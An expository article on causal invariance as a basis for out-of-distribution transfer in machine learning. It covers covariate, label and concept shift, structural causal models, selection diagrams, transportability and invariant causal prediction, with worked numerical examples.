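# Invariance and causal-mechanism assumptions as a basis for out-of-distribution transfer

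## Distribution shift, environments and causal mechanisms

Out-of-distribution transfer is the use of a prediction rule under conditions that differ from those that produced its training data. For example, a hospital may detect pneumonia on chest X-rays with a program trained on films from other hospitals, or a bank may score loan applicants with a model fitted before a recession. Such cases are common in machine learning, and accuracy often drops in them. One family of methods tries to prevent the drop by assuming that the causal process that produces the quantity of interest stays the same, even if much else changes. A rule that tracks this process should then keep working.

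### What a test score measures

Developers usually shuffle a dataset, train a model on most of it and test on the rest, so the training and test examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) that the data on which people later use the model generally follow a different distribution.

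A test score gives quite a strong guarantee about a classifier's performance on the distribution that supplied the test images. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average is likely to be from its expected value) puts the measured error rate within two percentage points of the true error rate on that distribution with a probability above 99.9%. The bound doesn't apply to any other distribution. If 2% of the test images show cows on beaches, a classifier can get all of them wrong and still score 98%, but it would score zero on a set containing only such images.

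Real drops in accuracy are less dramatic but common. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of 204 image classifiers trained on data from ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. Accuracy was more than 10% lower for all 204 on ImageNet-V2, which its makers assembled a decade later by the same procedure in an attempt to copy the original.

Some definitions make the problem precise. An *environment* $e$ is one set of conditions under which people collect data, with its own distribution over inputs $X$ and targets $Y$. A loss $\ell$ assigns each prediction a number for how bad it is, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a prediction rule $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

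$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools the training data and picks the rule $f$ with the smallest average loss. If the rule must work under new conditions, a more relevant measure is the *worst-case risk*, the largest risk $R^e(f)$ over a stated set of environments $e$.

Without a limit on the set of environments, no informative rule has an acceptable worst case, because the set could include an environment that reverses all the labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with a set that even includes environments in which someone has switched off the Sun. It then restricts the set to changes that leave the average value of the target, given its direct causes, unchanged and keep the target's noise within a finite range.

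### Cows, camels and backgrounds

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment that has become the field's standard example. Someone trains a classifier to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The classifier does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it classifies the landscape instead of the animal.

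The training pictures now come from two countries, with 80% of cows standing on grass in the first and 90% in the second. The other numbers in this example are invented. Camels stand on sand in the same proportions, and each country supplies equal numbers of cow and camel pictures. In a third country, absent from the training data, only 10% of the animals stand on their usual ground. A rule based on the animal's shape misclassifies 18% of pictures in every country, because some animals are far away or half hidden.

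| Rule | Risk, country 1 | Risk, country 2 | Risk, country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On the pooled training data, the background rule has an error rate of 15% and the shape rule 18%, so of the two, ERM would choose the background rule. The worst-case risk over the three countries is 0.90 for the background rule and 0.18 for the shape rule.

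A neural network can rely on a spurious correlation and still fit the training examples that contradict it. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes a network that reaches zero training error by classifying mostly green pictures as cows and mostly beige ones as camels, and memorizing the label of each training picture that breaks this pattern. Lopez-Paz also co-wrote the 2019 paper.

Shape is a *stable feature* in this example because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. Background is an *unstable feature*. Papers use many other names for these two kinds of feature, including core and non-core, content and style, and causal and non-causal. Many call the unstable kind "spurious", which can mislead, because grass does predict cows in both training countries. The change from 80% to 90% between those countries is the clue that it may not do so elsewhere. Shuffling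 the two countries' pictures together destroys that clue, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues object to shuffling. The makers of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, shuffled it so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers, and so discarded the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

### Three kinds of shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution of input and target:

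$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

The joint distribution of two variables X and Y can be factored as P(X)P(Y | X) or as P(Y)P(X | Y), and both factorizations are always correct. But when conditions change, one factorization may have a factor that stays fixed while both factors in the other change.

In *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, with altitude as the input and average annual temperature as the target. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both, so a rule learned in one country for predicting temperature from altitude should work in the other, at least approximately. A rule for predicting altitude from temperature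 would not, since it depends on how many high stations each country has.

In *label shift*, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed. For example, influenza causes fever in January much as it does in June, but more people have it in January. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If 5% of a clinic's patients have the flu in June, a patient with a fever has a 30% chance of having it. If 30% of patients have the flu in January, that chance rises to 77%. A diagnostic rule fitted in June would therefore badly underestimate the probability of flu in January.

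In *concept shift*, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes. A flat with the same floor area and location rents for more than it did ten years ago, and we cannot estimate the increase from old data on these features and rents, however large the dataset.

These categories overlap. $P(Y \mid X)$ changed in the flu example too, so label shift usually counts as concept shift under the definition above. This kind of concept shift can be corrected, since the clinic needs only the new share of flu patients to adjust its rule. The classification also depends on what $X$ includes. The cow pictures undergo covariate shift for a rule that uses the whole image, because the right label for a clear picture of the whole animal is the same in every country. For a rule that uses only the background, they undergo concept shift, because the probability of "cow" given the background varies between countries.

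A developer's options for handling a shift depend on whether they have any data from the new environment. In *domain adaptation* ("domain" is another word for environment), they have some, often inputs without labels. Under covariate shift, the standard remedy is to give more weight to training examples whose inputs are more common in the new environment. As *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) notes, this requires the training inputs to overlap with the new ones; weighting can't help with a kind of input that never occurred in training. In *domain generalization*, the developer has no data from the new environment and must rely on the training environments and an assumption about what could change. Causal models are one way to state that assumption.

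### Mechanisms and interventions

A *structural causal model* lists, for each variable, the rule that produces it:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the variable's *causal parents*, its direct causes within the model, and $U_i$ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other rules. The rule together with its noise is the variable's *mechanism*. No variable may cause itself, either directly or through other variables.

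Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2$$

The first two noise terms have variance $\sigma^2$ and the third has variance 1. For example, $X_1$ could be exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of the resulting illness, and $X_2$ a blood marker that the illness raises. The only causal parent of $Y$ is $X_1$. The marker correlates very closely with the illness but is an effect of it.

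An *intervention* replaces one or more of the rules and leaves the others unchanged. It may fix a variable at a constant or, less drastically, change the form of its rule or the size of its noise. It need not be deliberate. If the laboratory's instrument breaks and reads zero for everyone, the third rule becomes $X_2 := 0$, but people still fall ill from the toxin as before.

When $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the instrument works, the best linear rule that uses both exposure and the marker is roughly $0.09\,X_1 + 0.91\,X_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.91. The best rule that uses exposure alone predicts $Y = X_1$, with an error of 10. Once the instrument breaks, the error of the two-variable rule rises to 18.3, while that of the exposure rule stays at 10.

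The joint distribution of the three variables factorizes along the causal arrows into $P(X_1)\,P(Y \mid X_1)\,P(X_2 \mid Y)$, with one factor for each mechanism. It also factorizes, just as correctly, into $P(X_2)\,P(Y \mid X_2)\,P(X_1 \mid Y)$. If only the spread of exposure changes, as it might in another town, then only $P(X_1)$ changes in the causal factorization, while all three factors change in the reversed one.

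The approach's central assumption, which Schölkopf and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms, generalizes this behavior. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one mechanism provides no information about the others. The variables themselves can still depend heavily on each other, as exposure and illness do. Their further hypothesis, *sparse mechanism shift*, is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms rather than all of them.

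Neither claim implies that the *target's* mechanism will stay the same. Rents rose because the rule that maps flats to rents changed, which can happen even if that rule is completely independent of every other mechanism. Transfer therefore needs the extra premise that the target's mechanism has not changed, and the usual argument supports this only as a default assumption. According to *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), if $X$ causes $Y$, then $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ change independently across environments, so without further evidence it is often reasonable to assume that a change in $P(X)$ has left $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. This assumption seems reasonable for Austria and Switzerland, but it would probably fail for Austria and Norway, because latitude also affects temperature and the model omits it.

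In many machine learning tasks, the target causes the input. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) lists recognizing objects from images or sounds and inferring people's traits from their behavior. The flu example has the same form. Under the principle, $P(X \mid Y)$ is the distribution to hold fixed in such tasks, and label shift is the natural kind of shift to expect.

### From economics to machine learning

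The idea is much older than its use in computing. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo set it out in 1944 under the name *autonomy*, a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch. He used the example of a car driven on a flat, dry road. One can measure very accurately how its top speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal, and the resulting curve is accurate enough to use when driving. But the curve may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still describe some parts of the car whatever happens to the rest, and Haavelmo wanted economists to look for relations of that sort. He did not think analysis alone would find them. He called finding them an art that required factual knowledge and good guesses about how the world works.

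Schölkopf and colleagues trace the idea from Haavelmo through Herbert Simon to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Simon is credited with the criterion that the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. In Pearl's framework, each equation represents a mechanism that one can disrupt without disrupting the rest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains.

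In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that a relation is causal if and only if it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but turning the needle by hand does not cause a storm. A proper intervention must be independent of the outcome's other causes; otherwise, an experimenter could set the needle according to the air pressure, and its position would still predict storms. The intervention must also affect the outcome only through the variable being changed, a condition that a drug trial with a placebo effect violates.

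Lopez-Paz quotes Woodward's qualification, important for prediction, that invariance can be approximate and that a relation can be invariant under some changes but not others. A claim of invariance is therefore incomplete unless the changes are specified. Haavelmo had likewise treated autonomy as a matter of degree.

Serious work on this idea in machine learning began with *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which worked out what causal direction implies for covariate shift, concept shift and transfer between tasks. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that the work started from the intuition that causal mechanisms should be invariant, and that a classifier which learns them should be too. The group then noticed that most classifiers in use instead predicted causes from their effects. They concluded in the 2012 paper that a model can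 be expected to be robust to covariate shift when it predicts an effect from its cause.

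## Why predicting from causes can survive a change in conditions

In the toxin example, the severity of the illness is $Y := X_1 + N_Y$ and the blood marker is $X_2 := Y + N_2$. To simplify the arithmetic, we now give exposure $X_1$ mean zero and variance $v$, the noise $N_Y$ variance 1, and the marker's measurement noise $N_2$ variance $s$.

The training data come from a hospital with a good laboratory, where $s = 0.25$. Exposure predicts severity with a noise variance of 1, and the marker measures it with a noise variance of 0.25. The marker is four times as precise, so the best rule gives it four times the weight:

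$$\hat{Y} = 0.2\,X_1 + 0.8\,X_2$$

This rule has a mean squared error of 0.2. The rule "predict $X_1$" has an error of 1, so a developer who looked only at this hospital's data would have no reason to choose it.

A second hospital has a worse laboratory. Substituting the equations into the two-variable rule's prediction error gives

$$Y - 0.2\,X_1 - 0.8\,X_2 = 0.2\,N_Y - 0.8\,N_2$$

and therefore a mean squared error of $0.04 + 0.64s$. At $s = 25$ this comes to 16.04. The exposure rule's prediction error is just $N_Y$, which has variance 1 whatever the laboratory does.

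The two-variable rule has a lower error than the exposure rule until the laboratory's noise variance reaches $s = 1.5$, six times its training value, where the two rules are level. But the two-variable rule's error has no upper bound. Arjovsky and colleagues consider replacing the marker's equation with $X_2 := 10^6$, which would give the two-variable rule an error of about 640 billion. If both exposure and the marker can change without limit, "predict $X_1$" is the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk.

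### The general result

The exposure rule kept working because none of the changes altered the mechanism of $Y$ and because $N_Y$ is independent of exposure. More generally, suppose environments differ only by interventions on variables other than $Y$, and no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its causal parents. Then the distribution of $Y$ given its parents is the mechanism of $Y$, so this distribution and the best prediction from the parents are the same in every environment.

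A rule can be stable and still be poor, so stability alone is no reason to use it. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, supplied the missing step. They call a set of features $S$ *invariant* if the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in all environments. They proved that the conditional mean $f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$ then has the smallest possible worst-case squared error. For every continuous rule $f$,

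$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P\left[(Y - f_S(X))^2\right] \;\le\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P\left[(Y - f(X))^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ contains, apart from a technical condition, every distribution that leaves the relation between $X_S$ and $Y$ as it was in training.

The proof constructs an environment in which the other features are useless. Given any rival rule $f$ and any distribution $Q$ in $\mathcal{P}$, it keeps $Q$'s joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ but draws all the other features independently of both. The new distribution still belongs to $\mathcal{P}$ because the relation between $X_S$ and $Y$ is unchanged. The other features carry no information about $Y$, so $f$ cannot have lower error than $f_S$, the conditional mean of $Y$ given $X_S$. Since $f_S$ doesn't use the other features, its error is the same as under $Q$. So for every $Q$ in $\mathcal{P}$,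 there is a distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ under which the error of $f$ is at least as large as the error of $f_S$ under $Q$.

In the toxin example, this corresponds to a laboratory that mixes up its patients' samples at random. The readings have the same spread as before, with variance $v + 1.25$, but they belong to other people. A linear rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ then has the error

$$(1-a)^2\,v + 1 + b^2\,(v + 1.25)$$

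which is never below 1 and equals 1 only when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. With $v = 1$, the rule trained at the good laboratory has an error of 3.08.

The theorem identifies a rule whose worst-case error no other rule can beat, but it doesn't guarantee that the error is small. The exposure rule's error stays at 1 because the noise in $Y$ is equally large at every level of exposure. If severity varied more among heavily exposed people, the rule's error would rise in a heavily exposed town, though no other rule would have a smaller worst-case error.

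The result also holds under some changes less extreme than shuffled samples and readings of one million. According to *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020), no rule has a lower worst-case risk than the causal one if the possible environments include even one in which the inputs are independent of the noise in $Y$. An instrument that reads zero for everyone would create such an environment. If every possible change is mild, though, a rule that gives the marker some weight can do better.

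Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also analyze a model in which one feature is an effect of $Y$, and the strength of that effect varies randomly between environments with a mean of zero. On average across new environments, a least-squares rule trained on the pooled data has at least as much error as a rule that uses only the invariant features. If the mean isn't zero, the invariant rule is guaranteed to have lower average error only when the strength varies enough.

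### Invariant sets other than the parents

Suppose the second hospital has an equally good laboratory and differs only in how much exposure its patients have had. The weights 0.2 and 0.8 do not depend on $v$, so the two features together are also an invariant set. Adding the marker cuts the error to a fifth of the exposure rule's.

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) introduced the *selection diagram* to represent such differences. It starts from a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The researcher then adds a square node with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism might differ between two environments. If a variable has no arrow from a square node, the researcher assumes that its mechanism is the same in both.

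The diagram gives a test for invariance, which *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) applies to prediction. A set of features is invariant if it blocks every path between the square node and $Y$, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. An ordinary variable on a path blocks it when the set contains that variable. A *collider*, a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head, instead blocks the path unless the set contains the collider or one of its effects.

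The marker illustrates the rule for colliders. Before a doctor sees a reading, the laboratory's quality gives no information about how ill the patient is. Once the doctor has seen a very high reading, the laboratory's quality matters a great deal, because the reading probably means severe illness if the laboratory is good and may be noise if it is bad. A prediction that uses the marker therefore depends on the laboratory's quality.

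For the toxin example with $v = 1$, the test gives these results:

| Features used | Error in training | Invariant if only exposure differs? | Invariant if only the laboratory differs? | Invariant if both differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | No | Yes | No |
| $X_1$ | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $X_2$ | 0.22 | No | No | No |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.20 | Yes | No | No |

Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The source and target populations have different skin tones, which changes the mechanism of one symptom. The mechanism of the other symptom may also have changed. If it hasn't, the causes and that symptom together are an invariant set and could predict better than the causes alone. If it has, only the causes are safe to use as predictors.

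When there is no hidden confounding, the diagram determines a single best invariant set. It contains every feature except the direct effects of $Y$ whose mechanisms differ between environments and anything downstream of those effects. With hidden confounding, there may be as many as $2^{d/4}$ invariant sets among $d$ features that cannot be enlarged without losing invariance, or 1,024 sets for 40 features. Methods that search for invariant sets in data can compare only the source environments, so, as Kostin and colleagues point out, no amount of source data can establish that a set will remain invariant in the target environment.

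### Transportability

Pearl and Bareinboim developed selection diagrams for a related problem they call *transportability*. In this problem, researchers have run an experiment in one population and want to know the treatment's effect in another, where they can only collect observational data. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the distribution of the outcome $y$ when someone sets the treatment to $x$, and a star marks distributions in the new population.

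In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group $z$, and New Yorkers are older. If the populations differ only in age, the effect in New York is the average of the Los Angeles effects, weighted by New York's ages:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

To use invented numbers, suppose the treatment cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. If 70% of patients in Los Angeles are young, it cures 68% of patients there. If 40% of patients in New York are young, it would cure 56% there.

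Now suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and the scores differ between the cities. Proficiency is only a stand-in for age and affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, the unadjusted 68% is correct for New York. If the scores differ because the ages differ, 68% is wrong. The researchers can't tell which is the case because their records don't include age.

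Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if the data from both populations determine it uniquely in every model that fits the diagram. They conclude that transportability is causal, not statistical, because the right formula for transferring an effect depends on which mechanism differs between the populations. The knowledge in the diagram has to come from outside the data. They admit that this requirement is demanding but think it is better than the usual practice, in which researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

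An invariant predictor is the simplest case of transport because it needs no adjustment and no data from the target. For other cases, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, had the user mark the mechanisms likely to differ. Their *surgery estimator* deleted these from the factorized joint distribution, as though someone had set the corresponding variables by hand, and predicted from what remained. They proved that this finds stable relations in strictly more situations than a search for invariant sets does.

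The worst-case theorem does not automatically extend to such predictors. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives conditions under which a predictor that uses all the stable features has a higher worst-case risk than one that uses none of them. It proposes estimating the worst-case risk for each subset of stable features and choosing the subset with the lowest risk. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses selection diagrams to assess a given classifier's risk in the target environment.

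### Predicting effects from causes and causes from effects

Covariate shift and label shift correspond to two simple selection diagrams. In the diagram for covariate shift, the features cause the target and the square node points at the features. Conditioning on the features blocks the only path from the square node to $Y$, so $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed. In their 2012 paper on causal and anticausal learning, Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting from a DNA sequence how cells will splice it. Sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery has probably changed little in evolution. They also warn that, with limited data, a learning method may choose a simple function that fits well where the training inputs are common but may fit badly where the new inputs are common, even though $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same.

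In label shift, the target causes the features and the square node points at the target. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes an image of a 7, and sevens may be more frequent in one set of documents than in another. No set of features can block an arrow that points straight at $Y$, so no invariant predictor exists. The fixed quantity is $P(X \mid Y)$, from which Bayes' rule gives a new predictor once the new label frequencies $P'(Y)$ are available:

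$$P'(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P'(Y)}{\sum_{y} P(X \mid Y = y)\,P'(Y = y)}$$

The clinic needed this correction for flu in January. If people instead start using thicker pens, the square node points to the image, which makes the image a collider, and $P(Y \mid X)$ changes again.

All this limits the usefulness of the worst-case theorem. In a purely anticausal task, the target has no measured causes, so predicting from causes means giving the same answer for every input. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with a model in which hidden core factors, such as an animal's shape, determine the label and combine with non-core factors, such as the background, to produce the image. A classifier that recovers the core factors from the pixels therefore predicts the label from its causes. Their model seems reasonable when annotators label photographs by looking at them, but less so when the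 label is a disease that existed before the scan.

In many tasks, the features include both causes and effects of the target. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) points out that covariate shift then holds for all the features only if the environment has no direct influence on the effects, for the same reason that the toxin marker fails when the laboratory changes. People who assume covariate shift for all the features may not realise they are also assuming this.

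Schölkopf and colleagues also concluded that *semi-supervised learning*, in which a developer adds unlabeled inputs to a labeled training set, may help if the target causes the inputs. It should not help if the inputs cause the target, because $P(X)$ then contains no information about $P(Y \mid X)$. They supported this conclusion with a meta-analysis of results from three earlier studies.

### What the argument needs

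**The mechanism of $Y$ must stay the same.** Suppose a new variant of the toxin is twice as harmful, so that $Y := 2X_1 + N_Y$, while the laboratory is as good as in training. With $v = 1$, the error of the exposure rule rises from 1 to 2, while that of the two-variable rule rises only from 0.20 to 0.24, because the marker still tracks the illness whatever caused it. Predicting from causes is the worse choice here. Training data can't rule out such a change, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call invariance in the new environment a strong and untestable assumption. They also believe that nobody can prove anything nontrivial about domain generalization without an assumption of this type.

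**There must be no hidden confounding.** Suppose poorer people live closer to the source of the toxin and also become more severely ill for other reasons. Let $H$ stand for poverty, which nobody has recorded:

$$X_1 := H + N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + H + N_Y$$

If $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1, the best prediction from exposure is $1.5\,X_1$, with an error of 1.5. The slope exceeds the causal slope of 1 because high exposure is also a sign of poverty. Now the toxin enters the water supply, so exposure no longer depends on where people live. If exposure varies as much as before, the trained rule has an error of 2.5, while the causal rule "predict $X_1$" has an error of 2. The distribution of $Y$ given exposure has changed even though the mechanism of $Y$ is the same.

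The result of Christiansen and colleagues implies that the causal rule still has the lowest worst-case risk if such an environment is possible, but ordinary regression no longer estimates that rule correctly. One remedy is to use an *instrumental variable*, which influences exposure, is unrelated to poverty, and affects the illness only through exposure. Wind direction might meet these conditions.

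**Unmeasured causes must not change either.** An unmeasured cause can do damage even if it is independent of the measured ones. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, work through a polynomial example whose simplest version is

$$Y := \alpha_1 X_1 + \alpha_3 X_3 + \alpha_5 X_1 X_3 + \varepsilon$$

If $X_3$ is unmeasured and has mean $\mu_3$, the best prediction from $X_1$ is $\alpha_3\mu_3 + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_5\mu_3)X_1$, so both the intercept and the slope depend on $\mu_3$. Suppose $X_3$ is age, measured in decades from the training city's average, and the toxin harms older people more, with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_5 = 0.5$. The slope is 1 in the training city and 2 in a town whose residents are on average twenty years older. Recording age would solve this problem, so whether a relation is invariant depends on which variables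 the developer has measured.

**New inputs must lie within the training range, or the function must have a known form.** Learning a causal function perfectly over the training range may not determine its values outside it. Christiansen and colleagues proved this when the developer assumes only that the function is continuous. For any prediction rule and any number $c$, there is a model that fits the training distribution exactly but makes the rule's worst-case risk exceed the best possible by at least $c$. This is because the true function could change sharply just past the last training point. The problem arises in practice even for a normally distributed input, since a finite dataset always has a largest value.

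Stronger assumptions about the function make extrapolation possible. If it is linear everywhere, or continues in a straight line beyond the training range, its values inside the range determine its values outside it. A weaker assumption is that its slope never exceeds some number $K$. Two functions that agree on the training range can then differ by at most $2\delta K$ at a distance $\delta$ from it. If all possible environments break the link between the inputs and the noise in $Y$, the excess worst-case risk is therefore at most $4\delta^2K^2$. With $K = 1$, this bound is 0.04 at a distance of 0.1, 4 at a distance of 1 and 400 at a distance of 10, compared with an unavoidable noise variance of 1 in the toxin example.

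Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for image classifiers similarly requires that every value of the core factors in the new environment could have occurred in training. If so, a classifier that ignores the non-core factors and does as well as possible in training is also optimal in the new environment. The guarantee covers new backgrounds, but not a breed of cow whose shape never appeared in the training pictures.

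## Invariant causal prediction: testing which variables predict stably

The case for predicting from causes assumes that we already know which variables are the causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) showed how data can help identify them. If the causal parents of $Y$ predict it in the same way in every environment, then a set of variables whose relation to $Y$ changes between environments can't be the full set of parents. *Invariant causal prediction* (ICP) tests every set of variables for such changes, discards the sets that fail, and reports the variables that appear in all the remaining sets.

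### The procedure

The user supplies data on $Y$ and $p$ candidate variables from at least two environments and chooses an error rate $\alpha$, such as 5%. The procedure has three steps.

1. For each of the $2^p$ subsets $S$ of the candidates, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that a single linear rule with a single noise distribution $F$ describes $Y$ in every environment $e$:

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e_S\,\beta + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_S$$

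2. Accept every subset whose hypothesis the test does not reject at level $\alpha$.
3. Output the intersection $\hat S$ of all accepted subsets, meaning the variables that belong to every one of them. If the test rejects every subset, output the empty set.

For the empty set, the hypothesis is simply that $Y$ has the same distribution everywhere.

Peters and colleagues propose two tests for the first step. The first test fits a regression to all environments except one, predicts the target in the environment left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than noise would explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the prediction errors in each environment with those in the rest.

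In the toxin example, exposure $X_1$ causes illness $Y$, which raises the blood marker $X_2$. Suppose exposure has variance $v = 1$ and the laboratory's noise has variance $s = 0.25$ at the first hospital, while $v = 4$ and $s = 1$ at the second. With unlimited data, the four subsets give these results:

| Variables used | Best rule, hospital 1 | Error | Best rule, hospital 2 | Error | Accepted? |
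|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | 2.00 | $0$ | 5.00 | No |
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ | 1.00 | $X_1$ | 1.00 | Yes |
| $X_2$ | $0.89\,X_2$ | 0.22 | $0.83\,X_2$ | 0.83 | No |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $0.2\,X_1 + 0.8\,X_2$ | 0.20 | $0.5\,X_1 + 0.5\,X_2$ | 0.50 | No |

ICP accepts only $\{X_1\}$ and correctly outputs exposure.

If the hospitals differed only in exposure, $\{X_1, X_2\}$ would also be invariant. ICP would accept both it and $\{X_1\}$, and their intersection would still be $\{X_1\}$. More generally, Patel (2026) reports in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, under two conditions on how the environments differ, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents of $Y$ and none of its direct or indirect effects. The intersection is then the set of parents, because that set is itself invariant and every other invariant set contains it.

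### Why the output is often empty

Suppose instead that exposure has variance 1 at both hospitals and only the laboratories differ. The illness then has variance 2 at both, so ICP accepts the empty set. It also accepts $\{X_1\}$, but the two sets have no variable in common, so the output is empty.

This may seem like a failure, since exposure really does cause the illness. But if all the variables are normally distributed, a different model would produce exactly the same data at both hospitals. In this model the illness has no measured cause, and exposure is an effect of it:

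$$X_1 := 0.5\,Y + N_1, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2$$

Here $Y$ has variance 2 and $N_1$ has variance 0.5. No method could distinguish the two models using these data alone, so naming exposure as a cause would be a guess. The difference between the laboratories shows that the marker is not a cause, but it provides no evidence about whether exposure is one.

With a single environment, ICP accepts the empty set and names no causes, because there is no other environment in which the distribution of $Y$ could differ. With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge the set of causes ICP finds but never shrink it. Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with normally distributed noise, ICP finds all the parents of $Y$ if each other variable has an environment that intervenes on it alone and changes its mean or variance. A second environment that changes the noise of all these variables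 at once, by random amounts, is also enough. In practice, the environments often vary too little, and Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the output then easily collapses to the empty set.

Small samples have the same effect. In the table above, the illness variances are 2 and 5, a ratio of 2.5. With 20 patients per hospital, a standard test at the 5% level rejects equal variances only if the measured ratio exceeds about 2.5, so it would miss this difference roughly half the time. When it did, ICP would accept the empty set and output nothing.

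The faster test can fail even with unlimited data. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, give an example that could describe a dust meter that measures exposure with some noise. In one town, exposure has variance 1 and the meter's noise has variance 4. In the other, these values are reversed. The best weight on the meter's reading is 0.2 in the first town and 0.8 in the second, so the reading is not an invariant predictor. But the pooled regression uses a weight of 0.5, and its errors have variance 2.25 in both towns. The faster test therefore accepts both the reading alone and exposure alone, and the output is empty.

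### The guarantee

ICP's main attraction is a limit on false discoveries. Let $S^*$ be the true set of parents. If the assumptions hold and each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The parents $S^*$ predict $Y$ in the same way in every environment, so the hypothesis is true for $S^*$ and the test accepts $S^*$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. When it does, $S^*$ is one of the sets intersected to form $\hat S$, so $\hat S$ is a subset of $S^*$ and contains only parents.

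The procedure may run thousands of tests, but the proof depends only on the test of $S^*$. Wrongly accepting another set can only shrink the output, and wrongly rejecting one may enlarge it, but the output stays within $S^*$ as long as the test accepts $S^*$. ICP may still find nothing, since an empty output always satisfies the guarantee.

ICP also gives confidence intervals for the size of each causal effect. For each accepted set, it computes an ordinary interval for each coefficient from the pooled data and sets the coefficients of variables outside the set to zero. The final interval for a variable covers all of its intervals and zeros across the accepted sets. With probability at least $1 - 2\alpha$, the final intervals contain the true coefficients, because they can fail only if the test rejects $S^*$ or the interval computed from $S^*$ misses, and each of these has probability at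 most $\alpha$. An interval can exclude zero only if the variable belongs to every accepted set.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the intervals with data on 4,739 American high school pupils. They split the pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college, and looked for causes of completing a bachelor's degree. ICP accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of variables. Only two variables had 90% intervals that excluded zero: a pupil's score on an achievement test, which raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree, which lowered it. Because nobody knows the true causes, this example cannot show whether ICP identified them correctly.

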